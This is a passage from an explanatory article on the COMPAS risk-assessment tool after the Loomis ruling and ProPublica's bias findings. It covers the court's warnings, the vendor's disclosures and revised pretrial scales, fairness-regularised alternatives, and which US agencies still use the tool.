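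In a footnote the justices wrote that they were in no position to evaluate the research and endorsed none of it. The court had also refused, without giving a reason, Northpointe's request to file a brief on the history and accuracy of COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake, because the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get." Northpointe had an obvious financial interest, but the justices could have allowed for that, and they were already citing the company's manual.

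Each side stressed the parts of the ruling that suited it. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) emphasised the justices' concerns and the new warnings. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by the company equivant, emphasised that Wisconsin could continue to use COMPAS to help judges with sentencing. The company was right about the practical effect, because the scores stayed in the presentence reports.

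### Whether the warnings make a difference

There is little direct evidence on whether the five warnings have changed any sentences. The Loomis case is not encouraging, because the prosecutor and the judge both cited the scores even though the corrections department had put a clear warning in the presentence report. The scores may have had no effect on the sentence, as Horne said, but in that case the warning was not needed.

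The warnings are also of limited use because they contain no numbers. A judge learns from them that a score may be less reliable than it looks, but not by how much or in which direction it may be wrong for the person in court. The judge could ignore the score, discount it slightly or change nothing, and could defend any of these as taking the warnings into account. Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths and weaknesses and its relevance to the case. This would at least have given an appeal court something to examine, but the majority did not require it.

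Researchers could test whether the warnings affected sentencing by comparing the sentences of people with similar scores and records before and after July 2016. If the warnings led judges to rely less on the scores, the difference in prison sentences between low and high scorers should have shrunk.

The Wisconsin Department of Corrections responded to news reports with a fact sheet, *Evidence-Based Practices and COMPAS*, which said that COMPAS should not be the sole or deciding factor in a sentence and that the department "does not anticipate changing the way in which COMPAS is used". The switch to Wisconsin norm groups took effect four months before ProPublica's article, so it was not a response to it. The memo describes the switch as a normal step once the state had collected enough assessments of its own, which by then numbered over 250,000. It told staff to expect slight shifts in risk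 levels over time. The department did not rescore people it had already assessed.

### What the company has disclosed

Northpointe had published a good deal about COMPAS before ProPublica wrote about it. It had explained the scales one by one in a 2009 document on Michigan's state website and outlined the violence formula in the 2012 manual, but neither document gave the weights.

ProPublica reported that the company gave it the basics of the formula on Sunday 22 May 2016, the day before publication. The company said that education and employment counted toward the score but withheld the calculations, which it called proprietary. The 2012 manual had already listed vocation and education among the inputs.

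The recidivism scales were about as secret in 2019 as they had been before the dispute. In January 2018 equivant said there were six risk inputs but did not name them. It published a new edition of its manual, the *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core*, in April 2019, but Karp found it too vague to show what the inputs were.

The company was more open about its pretrial scale, which predicts missed court dates and new felony arrests before trial. Stanford Law School (2019) published a fact sheet on it that three of the company's researchers had reviewed. The attached documents list all eight items in the scale and show how they combine, but with a letter in place of each weight. On 29 May 2019 the company told the Stanford team that the weights were not available. The finished fact sheet of 20 June states instead that licensed users and "stakeholders" can see them, without explaining whether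 a defendant counts as a stakeholder.

The company did not change its position on bias. In 2016 Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected ProPublica's conclusion. *Continuing the Conversation On Bias*, a later undated article from equivant, calls it a myth that risk and needs assessments are inherently racist and says researchers have "thoroughly debunked" the claim. It accepts that racism is systemic in American society and that criminal records do not tell the whole story about a person. It adds, as reassurance, that less than a quarter of the data in a COMPAS assessment consists of fixed facts such as a criminal record.

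The reassurance in the company's article on bias is misleading because it describes the whole questionnaire, not the risk scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, drawing on Northpointe's 2015 manual, described the scores in the opposite way, as based largely on criminal history with limited use of factors that can change. The company had itself criticized *Science Advances* in 2018 for the same confusion between the risk score and the full assessment.

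### New scales and the reasons for them

The company has produced new versions of COMPAS scales, and two of them could be mistaken for answers to the charge of racial bias.

The second version of the pretrial scale leaves out the defendant's age. The company built it in 2009 and 2010, well before the dispute, so the omission was not a response to it, even though age accounts for some of the racial gap in error rates. The company used the records of 2,831 people charged with felonies in Kent County, Michigan. Its researchers reported at the time that removing age lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.688 to 0.673 after a correction for testing the scale on the same people used to build it.

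The other is the California Pretrial Assessment, which the company designed in 2018 to comply with SB 10, the state's law to end money bail. The documents attached to the Stanford fact sheet allow a comparison of its seven items with the eight in the older scale:

| Pretrial Release Risk Scale II | California Pretrial Assessment |
|---|---|
| Number of pending charges or holds | The same |
| Category of the most serious current offence | Whether the top charge is a felony property or fraud offence |
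| Number of jail sentences over 30 days | Number of jail sentences of 30 days or more |
| Number of missed court dates | The same |
| Number of arrests or charges while on pretrial release | Whether the person was arrested or charged on pretrial release and then convicted |
| History of drug abuse | The same |
| Length of time in the community | Left out |
| Employment | Left out |
| Not included | On probation or parole at the time of the offence |

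The California scale also does not weight its items. The software adds them up, so a defence lawyer could check the result by hand. The company said that defendants, judges and lawyers would be able to see the calculation, "addressing the need for full transparency".

Several of these changes match what critics wanted. The new scale drops employment and time in the community, which are tied to income, and it no longer counts an arrest during pretrial release unless a conviction followed. The revision is also the best documented case of political pressure changing one of the company's products, although the pressure came from California's legislation and not directly from ProPublica. The company cited SB 10 and transparency as its reasons and did not mention race.

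The published record does not show whether the changes made the scale fairer by either side's test. When the fact sheet came out, Stanford Law School reported that the company knew of no published study of how the older scale performed for any group. A study of the new scale was due in August 2019, after which the company planned to replace the older one in its California software. The following year, voters rejected SB 10, the law the new scale was built for. Both scales predict what happens before trial, whereas ProPublica's findings were about the general and violent recidivism scales, which the company did not change as part of this work.

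The main assessment now also has a revised version, COMPAS-R Core. According to *Behind-the-Scenes*, equivant's account of its development, customers wanted a tool they could explain to others, clear weights for each item and a shorter questionnaire. The page is undated, but it dates the origin of COMPAS to 1996 and describes it as having been in use for 25 years, which suggests about 2021. On its product page, equivant describes COMPAS-R Core as "point-additive" and transparent, with fewer items than the standard version.

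Customers may well have wanted weights they could explain because of years of public criticism of COMPAS as a black box. The company does not make that connection, however, and agencies have ordinary reasons to prefer a short form that staff understand. The account of the redesign does not mention racial bias. It says agencies can explain the points to the people they deal with, but does not say that defendants or outside researchers can see them. Standard COMPAS remains on sale beside the new version, so agencies can keep the old scales.

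There is no public evidence that the company changed the items, weights or cut-offs of its recidivism scales to equalise error rates. Leaving them unchanged would be consistent with its position since July 2016 that those error rates are the wrong test. A shorter formula may still have accidentally widened or narrowed the racial gap, and only a new study of its results would show which.

The Justice Department changed some items in PATTERN, the risk tool for federal prisons, after public comment, and outside researchers have tried to build fairness into its calculation. Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, found PATTERN poorly calibrated, since people of different races with the same score were rearrested at different rates. Developers of such tools usually choose the points that predict best. The researchers added a penalty that grows as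 those rearrest rates move apart, and required that a more serious record never lower a person's score and that rehabilitation programmes never raise it. Calibration improved with very little loss of predictive accuracy, as the overall AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.77. But this method enforces calibration, the kind of fairness that Northpointe defended and that COMPAS came close to in Broward without any penalty, so it would not remove the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported.

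### Where agencies still use COMPAS

It is hard to tell who has dropped COMPAS, partly because the company does not publish a list of its customers. The company told Stanford Law School that two California counties used its pretrial scale but that its contracts barred it from naming them.

The name COMPAS is also ambiguous, because it can mean the risk scores or the case management software in which staff record them. That software, now called the Northpointe Suite, also runs other organisations' tools, including the Level of Service Inventory-Revised and the Ohio Risk Assessment System. An agency can therefore use the software without the COMPAS scores, and can remain an equivant customer after giving them up.

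Broward County, whose records started the dispute, seems to have stopped using COMPAS for pretrial release. *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2024), a report by OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office, covers 32 pretrial programmes in 2023, including Broward's large programme, which had 66 staff and 10,136 participants that year. Nineteen of the 32 used a risk tool. The report lists all nine tools that the programmes reported, and COMPAS is not among them.

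The report gives no date or reason for any change in Broward, so it cannot show that ProPublica's article caused one. Judge John Hurley said he no longer relied on COMPAS, which suggests that its influence on bail there was fading before the article came out. The county could still use COMPAS for other purposes, such as probation, which the report does not cover.

California's prison system had doubts about COMPAS long before the argument over race. In 2007 two psychologists, Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden, reviewed the tool for the state's corrections department and could not recommend using it for individual prisoners. They found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among people released from the state's prisons. The department's own study in 2010 was more favourable. The general scale reached an AUC of 0.70, the conventional standard, but the violent scale fell short.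 The Wisconsin Supreme Court summarised both studies in *Loomis*.

Official information about California's more recent use is patchy, beyond the two unnamed counties that were using the pretrial scale in 2019.

New York has had its own version, NYCOMPAS, for decisions ranging from pretrial release to the supervision of people on probation. The state's criminal justice agency tested the general scale in 2012 and called its accuracy satisfactory, and the Wisconsin justices cited this finding in the tool's favour. There is no clear public evidence that New York dropped or limited NYCOMPAS because of the later dispute.

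Michigan continued to use COMPAS in sentencing after ProPublica's article. In 2017 the state was still teaching officers how to include the results in presentence reports.

Michigan's corrections department planned to begin testing a newer prediction system in some of its prisons for men on 1 December 2026, according to Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*. The system, which the nonprofit Recidiviz helped to develop, uses continuously updated data to predict violence inside prison and so help decide a prisoner's security level. The department expects the system's predictions to be about 30% more accurate but has not explained how it got that figure. COMPAS predicts new offences in the community, and the announcement does not present the new system as a replacement for it.

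Wisconsin's corrections system still relies heavily on COMPAS. In a report on preparing prisoners for release, the state's Department of Corrections says that it assesses people with COMPAS from intake onward, and that the results influence which programmes they enter and how closely officers supervise them.

For bail, however, some Wisconsin counties chose the Public Safety Assessment. WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) reported that Milwaukee County was using it, Dane County was testing it in a randomised trial, and seven more counties had agreed to try it, including La Crosse, where Loomis was sentenced. The Public Safety Assessment has been free for any jurisdiction to use since July 2018, and its nine factors are public. The counties wanted to identify people they could safely release without bail. The article does not describe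 the choice as a rejection of COMPAS, and these counties may not have used COMPAS for bail before.

State auditors examined Wisconsin's probation and parole system in 2023 and recommended that staff complete risk and needs assessments on time. They also recommended that the department look for differences in how it supervised people of different races and ages, and determine whether any were inappropriate. They did not ask the department to replace COMPAS.

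The Wisconsin Department of Corrections agreed and, in its *DOC Response and Status Updates to LAB Recommendations*, promised quarterly reports, broken down by race and age, on matters such as how often officers override an assessment to supervise someone more strictly. These reports could show whether staff treat Black and white people with the same score differently. To find out whether the scores themselves wrongly flag more Black people in Wisconsin, the department would also have to check who was arrested again, as ProPublica did in Broward.
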